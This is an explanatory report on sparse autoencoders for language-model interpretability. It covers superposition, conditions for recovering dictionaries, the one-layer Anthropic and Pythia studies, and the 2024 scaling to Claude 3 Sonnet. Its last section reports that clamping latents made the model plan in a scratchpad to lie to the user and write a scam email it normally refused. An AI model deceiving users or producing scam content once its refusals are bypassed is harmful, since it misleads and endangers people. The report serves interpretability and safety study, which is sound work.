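# Sparse autoencoders and the search for a decomposition of neural network activations that holds on every input

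## Background: superposition, sparse codes and what "every forward pass" asks for

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. A complete list that worked on any text the model could be given would let a researcher read off what the model represents at any moment. A list that works only on the texts researchers checked would be much less useful, but testing on those texts can't distinguish it from a complete one.

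### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. In a forward pass, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the central vector in a transformer is the residual stream, a running total at each token to which every layer adds its output. The residual stream has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use as a test case.

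The layers also contain feed-forward blocks, or MLPs. Each block takes the residual stream as input, computes a set of hidden units called neurons, applies a non-linear function to each one separately and adds the result back to the stream. Neurons were the natural first place to look for meaning, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains why. Because the non-linearity acts on one neuron at a time, the neurons' axes are special, and there is some reason to expect training to align concepts with them. The residual stream has no such special axes. If it is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the inverse is applied in the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, even though the coordinates are entirely different.

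Some neurons line up with concepts, such as the neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. A unit that responds to one concept is called monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues found such neurons rare in language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note the same mixing in attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) and in biological neurons. A neuron's strongest activations over a large body of text may all fit one concept while its weaker activations belong to others, so anyone who looks only at the top examples will mistake it for monosemantic.

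### Features as directions

If single neurons are the wrong units, perhaps other directions in the same space are the right ones. The linear representation hypothesis puts this as a formula:

y = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here y is the activation, each dᵢ is a fixed direction that belongs to one feature, and each zᵢ is the strength of that feature at the current token. A feature is a variable that the model itself is hypothesized to represent. The term is loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively settle on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways, and only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear.

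There are decent reasons to believe that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Older work on word vectors found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, on which some concepts are directions, from a strong version, on which all of them are. The weak version has a lot of support, but experiments have refuted the strong one for some models. This matters for any decomposition meant to hold on every input, because a sum of feature directions can't capture a feature stored non-linearly, however many directions it includes.

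A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use such overlapping directions to store more features than they have dimensions. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others appear faintly active too. A network can tolerate this if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active and few are active together.

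Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons at once, since with more features than neurons some neurons must serve several. The inference doesn't run the other way. A network could spread a small number of perpendicular features over all its neurons, and every neuron would look mixed without any superposition. (Whether neurons in real language models are in superposition at all is still in dispute.)

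Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition does arise in a network small enough to draw. They generated artificial features, each of them zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the list of features x into a smaller vector with a matrix W, then tried to recover it with the same matrix transposed, a bias b, and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

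x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimised the squared error of the recovery, with more weight on more important features. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

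The ReLU makes the difference because it sets negative interference to zero. For three equally important, equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between any two directions and an overlap of −½. If one feature is active at strength 1 and there is no bias, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, which the ReLU turns into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. The readings are wrong when more than one feature is active. With two features active at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. With all three active, the directions cancel and every reading is 0.

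Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced core results, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real models. They could check the answer only because they had made up the features themselves, and nobody has a list of a language model's features.

### Many codes for one activation

An interpretability researcher has to work backward from a known activation y to the strengths that produced it, which together form a code. When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many codes fit y.

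In the triangle example, the three unit directions satisfy d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. If the activation is y = 2d₁ + d₂, one code for it is (2, 1, 0). Adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change y, so (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are also codes for it. Every code for y has the form (2 + t, 1 + t, t), and we can't tell from y which one produced it.

A rule that no strength may be negative and at most two may be active leaves only (2, 1, 0). If t is above zero, all three directions are active, and if t is below zero, the third strength is negative. The same argument works for any other point in the plane, by shifting all three strengths equally until the smallest is zero. Both parts of the rule are necessary. If negative strengths were allowed, (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) would also qualify, and if all three directions could be active, so would any t above zero. Sparse autoencoders apply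 a similar rule. Their units, called latents, normally take no negative values, and training pushes most of them to zero at any one token.

The code the rule picks can differ from the model's own. Suppose all three features were active, at strengths 3, 2 and 1. The rule still returns (2, 1, 0), which reconstructs the activation perfectly but gets two strengths wrong and omits the third feature. Because the reconstruction is perfect, we can't detect these mistakes from the reconstruction error. A decomposition that holds on every forward pass therefore requires the model to stay sparse on unusual inputs as well as ordinary text, since the code will be wrong on inputs where it doesn't.

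For larger dictionaries the condition is similar. Write D for the dictionary, the matrix whose columns are the directions, and call a code k-sparse if at most k of its entries differ from zero. Unique recovery requires that no two different k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same vector. If they did, D(z − z′) would be zero, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. So D must not send any non-zero vector with 2k or fewer active entries to zero. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use a standard condition that guarantees this, the restricted isometry property of order 2k:

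(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖² for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries, with δ below 1

This condition means that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. Two different sparse codes then can't produce the same activation, and if δ is small, they can't produce nearby activations either. The triangle meets the condition for k = 1, with δ = ½. It fails for k = 2, where codes were unique only because negative strengths were banned.

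In favourable cases, the condition requires few dimensions. A random dictionary of n directions satisfies it with high probability once the number of dimensions reaches some multiple of k log(n/k). Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that, with a multiple of one, about 920 dimensions are enough for a million concepts with a hundred active at once. In their simulations the multiple is closer to two, which would double the figure but still fit within a typical transformer width of 4,096. Reading off each concept with a purely linear function, as a simple classifier does, would take about 20,000 dimensions, so a feature can be stored linearly even when a linear function can't read it.

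Learned dictionaries are not random, though. If two unit directions have a cosine of 0.9, switching one on instead of the other moves the code by a squared distance of 2 but the activation by only 0.2, so δ must be at least 0.9. When directions are this close, a little noise can swap one latent for the other. The most direct test is to find the smallest set of linearly dependent columns, but this usually takes too much computation for a large dictionary.

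All of this assumes that the dictionary is known. Recovering it from activations alone is harder. For any invertible matrix M, (DM)(M⁻¹z) equals Dz, so a different dictionary with different codes can produce identical activations. Sparsity helps again, because most of these alternative dictionaries need denser codes. Classical theorems show that the activations determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its columns, if the codes are sparse and varied enough.

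There is reason to worry that the training text won't be varied enough. Suppose two features always occur together at equal strength in that text. A sparsity rule then favours replacing their separate directions with the single direction d₁ + d₂, which needs fewer active entries. The merged direction fails on the first text that contains only one of the two features. Something related happened inside the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which stored a correlated pair as a single combined direction when they had too few dimensions to keep the features separate. Training may also fail to find the right dictionary, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues stress that a theorem proving it identifiable is then of little use.

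### Claims about all inputs

A dictionary that mostly works would be enough for many purposes. The demand for more comes from AI safety. Elhage and colleagues want grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they see no established way to show this. They propose listing every feature, an approach called enumerative safety. If every neuron were monosemantic, researchers could go through the neurons one by one, but in a network with superposition they would first need the dictionary to decompose each activation into its features. With the full list, they could make universally quantified claims, meaning claims about all features, and so argue that certain mechanisms do not exist anywhere in the model. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

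In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) contrasts this with normal practice in machine learning, which measures average performance over a known distribution of data. Safety concerns worst-case behavior on inputs unlike any in the test set. With a complete set of features, researchers could check a finite list instead of an endless supply of possible inputs. Olah rightly calls this idea vague and highly speculative. Even a complete list wouldn't be enough to rule out deception, which could arise from a combination of features that each look harmless. But the argument needs a complete list, because a deception feature missing from a partial list could still exist in the model.

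This is also why Elhage and colleagues reject studying a network on only some of its inputs. In one experiment, they trained a toy network with ten dimensions on two groups of ten features, where the features within a group always occurred together. The network gave each group its own set of nearly perpendicular directions and let the two sets overlap. A researcher who studied only inputs from the first group would find ten nearly perpendicular directions in ten dimensions and see no superposition. That description would be accurate for those inputs, but it would miss the second group of features, which the network represents in the same ten dimensions. They argue that safety claims need descriptions that hold both across the full distribution of inputs and outside it.

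In the forum post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (February 2024) released twelve dictionaries of about 25,000 latents each. Commenters argued over how much it mattered that the model predicted text somewhat worse when it ran on the dictionaries' reconstructions of its activations. One thought that explaining narrow tasks, or monitoring a model, didn't require accuracy across all text. Another replied that on a narrow enough set of inputs almost any decomposition reconstructs perfectly. For a single token, for example, each layer produces one activation vector, and a dictionary whose only entry is that vector reproduces it without error. If the vector is called "the feature", a single multiplication "explains" how the feature at one layer gives rise to the feature at the next, but this explanation is useless on other prompts.

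The trick works for any number of activations. A dictionary with one direction for each activation has zero error and exactly one active latent per token, the best possible score on both measures. A dictionary of 25,000 latents could memorise a hundred prompts of 250 tokens in this way. Sharkey and colleagues describe dictionaries reaching the same end point, with one latent per datapoint, when researchers keep enlarging them to reduce the error. Bloom's dictionaries were far from this point because they were trained on 300 million tokens, or about 12,000 per latent. The commenter worried about an intermediate case, where one set of latents fits one kind of text, a second set fits another, and the two together don't give a single account of the algorithms that the network runs.

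The commenter who had defended narrow explanations wasn't persuaded, and gave two replies. The first was that large models might really be collections of separate heuristics, in which case a patchwork description would be the true one. The second was that some detailed studies of narrow tasks had held up fairly well on deliberately altered prompts. The second reply seems to me the right kind, because it appeals to prediction rather than fit. Narrow explanations may still be true, but the single-token case shows that good reconstruction on a narrow set is not evidence for them by itself, and that the evidence has to come from inputs outside the set.

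### Four requirements

A robust decomposition, then, is one fixed dictionary that accounts for the activations of every forward pass. This definition implies four requirements, which this report uses to sort the evidence. The field has not agreed on them as a standard.

1. Little is left over on any input. The gap between the activation and its reconstruction stays small everywhere, including on rare and strange text.
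2. Each latent keeps its meaning on every input.
3. Another training run, with a different random start, finds the same latents.
4. The model's own computation uses them.

Researchers can measure the first directly on whatever text they have, but they usually report averages, which can look excellent even when a few inputs have large errors. The second is harder to measure because researchers have to say what a latent means before they can tell whether its meaning has changed. In the triangle example, the input with all three features active had zero error but the wrong code, so the first can hold without the second. In both cases, a finite number of tests can refute the claim but can't prove it, so a proof would have to come from the structure of the model or the dictionary.

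The third requirement matters a great deal for enumeration. Even if two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, a feature missing from one may be in the other, and no one could say which to go through. In the discussion under his post, Bloom compared this to DNA sequencing, where laboratories run the same sample many times, and suggested training many autoencoders on one model to see whether they agree. Agreement would not be proof, because every run could make the same mistake.

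Fourth, a direction can carry information that the network never uses as a unit. Olah describes an image classifier in which one layer has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a later layer combines them into a dog-head detector. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, will find an accurate "dog" direction in the earlier layer even though that layer has no dog feature yet. To find out whether the network uses a direction as a unit, researchers have to change the activation along it and see how the rest of the model responds, or trace the weights that read it.

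## A one-layer transformer, 2023: how a sparse autoencoder is trained and a latent called monosemantic

Sparse autoencoders are older than language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding in the 1990s while studying how the visual cortex might represent images with few active neurons. Machine-learning researchers later built autoencoders that were also meant to represent each input with few active units. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of that work, describes the L1 penalty, which adds a term proportional to the sum of the activations to the training loss, as the most natural way to make an autoencoder sparse, but notes that few papers used it.

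In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge applied the L1 version to superposition in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report for the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions, added about five of them at a time to make activations, and trained an autoencoder on the sums. To their slight surprise, it recovered almost all the directions. It still worked well when they varied the penalty by nearly a factor of ten or made the dictionary up to eight times longer than the true list. For a small language model, where nobody knows the true directions, they could only compare dictionaries with each other. They matched each direction in one dictionary to the closest direction in a larger one and averaged the cosines. The average never rose above about 0.4, so most directions had no close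 match in the larger dictionary.

Sharkey later blamed too little training. He also regretted publishing a tentative guess that the model's 256 dimensions held over 100,000 features, because many readers took it more seriously than he had intended. In April 2023, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* estimated that a much smaller model had between 512 and 1,024 features in a layer of 64 neurons.

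Two fuller studies followed that autumn. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, decomposed the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, decomposed the neurons of a transformer with a single layer, which they had trained at the AI company Anthropic, and put individual latents through a much longer series of tests. (Both papers call latents "features".)

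### The autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation y into a list of latent strengths z, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation ŷ. Bricken and colleagues used this version:

z = ReLU(E(y − b) + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

Here b is a learned offset that starts near the middle of the data. The columns of the dictionary D are called decoder vectors. For each latent, the encoder multiplies the centred activation by that latent's row of the encoder matrix E, adds the latent's bias from c and applies the ReLU, so a negative bias works as a threshold.

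Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to minimise the average of

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent strengths multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. The researcher wants to limit the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the penalty uses the sum of the strengths instead. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

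The decoder vectors must all have length 1. Otherwise, doubling every decoder vector and halving every strength would cut the penalty in half without changing the reconstruction.

The loss has no term for meaning or for the model's predictions. Training therefore doesn't reward a latent for firing on one concept or for changing the output in a sensible way, so it counts as evidence when a latent does either.

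In a small example of the arithmetic, the activation is y = (4, 5), the offset is b = (1, 1), and the dictionary directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the biases are 0, 0 and −0.5, and λ = 1.

1. Subtracting the offset leaves (3, 4).
2. The encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1 for the first latent, −6 + 4 = −2 for the second, and 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5 for the third.
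3. The ReLU gives z = (0, 0, 4.5), so one latent is active.
4. The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (3.7, 4.6).
5. The reconstruction misses by (0.3, 0.4), a squared error of 0.25. The penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75.

The code (3, 4, 0) would reconstruct the activation exactly, but its penalty is 7. The loss is therefore lower with the single direction d₃ than with the pair d₁ and d₂, even though d₃ leaves a small error.

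In this example, the first two encoder rows differ from the matching decoder vectors. If they were the same and the biases were unchanged, all three latents would fire and the reconstruction would overshoot the centred activation by nearly a factor of two. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained autoencoders, where latents with similar decoder vectors had encoder rows that tilted away from each other, which kept one latent from activating the other. Cunningham and colleagues instead forced the two sets of weights to match, which halves the memory and makes it clear which direction represents each latent.

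The encoder computes the code for each activation in a single pass. Classical sparse-coding algorithms run a separate search for each activation and can find better codes. Bricken and colleagues chose the encoder partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information that the model itself cannot access, since the model's layers do the same kind of one-pass arithmetic as the encoder.

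### Shrinkage

The third latent fired at 4.5, although a strength of 5 would have made the reconstruction perfect. The encoder bias I chose isn't to blame, because 4.5 really is the cheapest strength. With only that latent active at strength s, the loss is

(5 − s)² + λs

which is smallest at s = 5 − λ/2. The L1 penalty takes the same amount, λ/2, from a strong activation and a weak one. A true strength of 1 would become 0.5, and a true strength of 0.4 would become zero. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives this constant subtraction and points out that it removes any feature weaker than the amount subtracted.

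Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call the bias "shrinkage". To correct it, they use one part of the encoder to choose which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly. Other later designs drop the L1 penalty altogether.

The effect is large in practice. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a test that refits only the latents' strengths in a trained L1 autoencoder, keeping the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed. Refitting closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average. It produced no such shift in an autoencoder that has no L1 penalty and instead keeps a set number of the strongest latents.

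Refitting can mostly repair this for strong activations. Weak activations are a bigger problem for a decomposition meant to hold on every input, because a feature pushed to zero is missing from the code, and refitting the active latents can't restore it.

### Dead latents and the size of the dictionary

The ReLU can also produce dead latents, whose values before the ReLU are negative for every training activation. A dead latent never fires, and small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent can't revive it.

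Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step training run. They counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps. At each restart, they measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activations and drew one activation for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that poorly reconstructed activations were chosen more often. They then set the latent's decoder vector to point in that activation's direction. The new encoder row pointed the same way, but they scaled it to a fifth of the average length for live latents so that the latent would fire weakly at first and have little effect on the reconstruction.

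In the main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 latents still never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers could make sense of hardly any of the 292, which they think are by-products of training. They excluded both groups from later analyses, so their statistics describe the remaining 3,636. Cunningham and colleagues had more trouble with MLP layers. When they trained a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to score.

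Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the work on another one-layer model. None of his latents were dead, but more than half fired extremely rarely, and almost all of these rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them fired together, though an input like that would barely change the average number of active latents. The shared direction appeared again with other random seeds, but he couldn't work out what it meant.

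Researchers also had to choose how many latents to train, and they had no reliable way to measure the right number. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They tried to identify the best dictionary with a single score, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and its data, but this score didn't track how interpretable the latents were. As dictionaries grew, rarer latents kept appearing and broad ones kept splitting into narrower ones, which suggests that even the largest dictionary hadn't captured all the model's features. Cunningham and colleagues varied λ and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve. They read this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is the correct one.

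### The 512-neuron layer

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition. Even when only one neuron was active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic, because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss. Suppose that a text is always in one of four equally likely contexts, each of which determines a different next token, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers concluded that they would have to decompose models after training.

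The researchers chose nearly the simplest model that needs decomposing, with one attention block, one MLP of 512 neurons, and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. It was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. With only one layer, a latent's effect on the output is almost linear, so the researchers could calculate it from the weights. They collected activations for 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages of the Pile, and trained each autoencoder on about eight billion of these activations. That is roughly two million activations for every latent in the main dictionary, far too many for the latents to memorise individually.

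### One latent, tested

The latent described most fully in "Towards Monosemanticity" responds to Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. Testing this required an independent way to decide which tokens are in Arabic script. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, keeps Arabic letters in their own blocks, so a simple program can estimate how much more likely a string is to appear in Arabic script than in text generally.

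Specificity is the share of a latent's firing that falls on the concept. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is 98% when the latent's activation is above 5, but only 25% when the latent is barely active.

Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they change the model's predictions most. This is a good argument about ordinary text, where a few stray weak activations do little damage. It's less reassuring if the latent has to keep one meaning on every input, because when it is barely active, the odds are three to one that the text isn't Arabic. The researchers raise the possibility that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the one they wanted to find, which could make its weak activations inconsistent.

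The latent does less well on sensitivity, the share of the concept that it catches. In a random sample of text, it missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the". A different Arabic latent fired on exactly those tokens. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character in two, the main latent fires only on the last piece, and a third latent fires on the first. The researchers don't give a percentage for sensitivity. They report a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's strength and the program's score over 40 million tokens, and both false alarms and misses lower that figure. So text can contain Arabic even when the latent doesn't fire, and a monitor would have to track several latents at once.

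The most convincing evidence is the latent's effect on the output. The model assigns each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the weights show which logits a latent raises. This latent has little effect on most tokens but gives a large boost to a small, separate cluster of Arabic characters and fragments of them. When the researchers subtracted the latent from the activations and ran the rest of the model, predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while predictions of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts got better. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed strength, and the model generated text that fitted the label. The autoencoder was not trained on the model's output, so these results are good evidence that the model uses this direction.

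No single neuron responds to Arabic the way the latent does. A search for neurons with Arabic among the 20 examples that activate them most strongly found only one, and just one of its 20 examples was Arabic. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent's responds to a mix of non-English languages. The latent's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude.

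To test whether the latent was specific to one model, the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random start and trained a separate dictionary on it. One of the new latents also responded to Arabic script, and its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. Across all the latents they analysed, the median correlation with the best match in the second dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. That is high for two separately trained models, but for half the latents, even the best match had a correlation of 0.72 or less.

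They ran similar tests on three other latents:

| Concept | Correlation with the program's score | Correlation with the counterpart in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (binary data written as letters and digits) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The middle column partly measures how good the programs are. In nearly all the examples where the DNA latent and its program differed, the text was DNA that the program had missed. The base64 program also responds to hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent.

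The researchers admit that they cherry-picked these four latents because a program can recognise the concepts. Most latents have vaguer subjects, such as text about fantasy games. The researchers also measured all the correlations on the Pile, the dataset they used to train the transformer and the autoencoder. A sample of 40 million tokens would probably miss a second meaning that appears once in 100 million, and it could not include one that appears only in some other kind of text.

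### Scores for ordinary latents

To see whether the four latents were typical, Adam Jermyn, one of Bricken's colleagues, scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave each up to 14 points, based on how confident and specific his interpretation was and how well it fitted both the activating text and the boosted tokens. He judged examples from 11 evenly spaced bands of activation strength, so that weak activations would count as well as strong ones. The median latent scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The comparison rests on one annotator and 162 latents and neurons. Examples from the stronger bands fitted his interpretations better than those from the weaker ones, as they had for the Arabic latent.

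Thousands of latents are too many to score by hand, so both of the 2023 studies adapted an automated procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had devised for neurons. A language model reads passages in which a latent fires and writes a short description. A language model then uses only that description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on each token of new passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

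Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write the descriptions and GPT-3.5 make the predictions. They tested each latent on five passages where it fired strongly and five random ones. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, their latents scored far higher than individual dimensions, random directions and two older ways of decomposing data. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. When they tested only on random passages, the scores fell for every method, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in the early layers.

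A latent can score well without being monosemantic. Cunningham and colleagues print the scores of the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, which range from −0.11 to 0.57. GPT-4 described the highest-scoring latent as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns, so by that description it is polysemantic. It scores well because the description predicts its activations, which is all the procedure measures.

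Half strong and half random passages make an easy test, since it mostly involves telling large activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues therefore drew examples from the whole range of strengths. Their model, Claude, still predicted latents much better than neurons. It also judged, from the description alone, whether given tokens were among those that a latent makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. (Latents from a model with shuffled weights do surprisingly well on some scores of this kind, which makes a high score harder to interpret.)

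These samples contain far more activations than ordinary text does. When the researchers reweighted the examples to match how often each latent fires, many latents' scores dropped close to zero. Most latents are inactive on nearly every token, so even a small rate of false positives produces many more predicted activations than real ones. The reweighted score is also flawed, because a description that predicts almost no activity can score well. Still, the original high scores show that the descriptions fit passages chosen to include the latent's activity. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could predict that activity on a random page.

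### What the dictionary leaves out

Even if every latent were perfectly monosemantic, the dictionary could be missing features. Bricken and colleagues call completeness the question they are least able to answer. Their main evidence comes from replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. They compare this with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero:

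share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The main dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. Both figures probably overstate how well the dictionaries work, because setting a whole layer to zero does unusual damage, which makes any replacement look good. The researchers also report that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reaches similar percentages. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 25 to 40.

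A share of the average loss is also a poor guide to how many features are missing, because rare features contribute little to it. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, with each further gain requiring more latents than the last. For example, if the layer helps about as much on Arabic script as on other text, a dictionary that preserved none of that benefit on Arabic would score only about a tenth of a percentage point lower.

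## Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, 2024: millions of latents in production models

A one-layer transformer learns little beyond which words tend to follow which. After the 2023 studies, nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that people use, or whether training them would cost too much. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. About two weeks later, a group at OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4.

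### Up to 34 million latents

Templeton and colleagues decomposed the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training the autoencoder takes less compute. The stream also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, which helps if the model spreads one feature over several of them.

They kept the L1 penalty but let the decoder vectors have any length, and multiplied each latent's strength by the length of its vector in the penalty. This closes the same loophole as fixing the lengths at 1. They trained three dictionaries:

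| Latents | Share dead | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35% unexplained even on ordinary text.

The researchers counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of those latents may fire only rarely, since a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens on average has about a 43% chance of not firing in a sample that size.

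The researchers planned the largest run using scaling laws, which are trends fitted to small runs and extended to bigger ones. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so a fixed amount of compute has to be divided between the two. The lowest loss they could reach fell roughly as a power law in compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same proportion. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The researchers used these trends to choose the length of the 34-million-latent run and the learning rates. The loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, not how good the latents are, but they used it because dictionaries with a low loss also tended to have interpretable latents.

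### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known latent, from the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations fall on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also fall on similar bridges, other monuments and San Francisco landmarks. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. When the researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several other languages, this latent had the highest average activation in each one.

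A simple program can recognise Arabic script but not every mention of a bridge, so Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, graded about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). It gave strong activations high grades and weak activations lower ones, the same pattern as for the Arabic latent. The researchers could not rigorously measure the latent's sensitivity, which is how often it activates on text about the bridge.

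To test the latent's effect, they clamped it, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value c:

1. Split the activation y into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error.
2. In the reconstruction, replace the latent's strength zᵢ with c.
3. Add the error back and run the rest of the model.

They did this at every token. Everything except the one latent cancels, so the new activation is

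y′ = y + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the latent's direction. If the latent was inactive, clamping just adds c times its direction.

Clamping the latent to ten times its highest observed strength made Sonnet begin to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Interesting results typically required strengths outside the observed range. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they were raising only one latent, when related latents would normally be active too. At around a hundred times the maximum, the output turned into nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

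Some latents that fire on code respond to more than particular words. One fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to three times its maximum, the model output an error for correct code. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum and gave the model faulty code, the model output the result the code would have produced without the bug. Another latent fires on functions that add numbers. When they clamped it to five times its maximum while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3 instead of 2 and produced an explanation that the function returns the sum.

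### Deception, bias and dangerous content

The researchers also looked for latents related to harm and found ones for secrecy, manipulation, sycophantic praise, racist slurs, security holes in code, scam emails and the development of biological weapons. Several changed the model's behavior in the expected way. With the secrecy latent set to five times its maximum, the model planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user. With the scam latent set to ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write.

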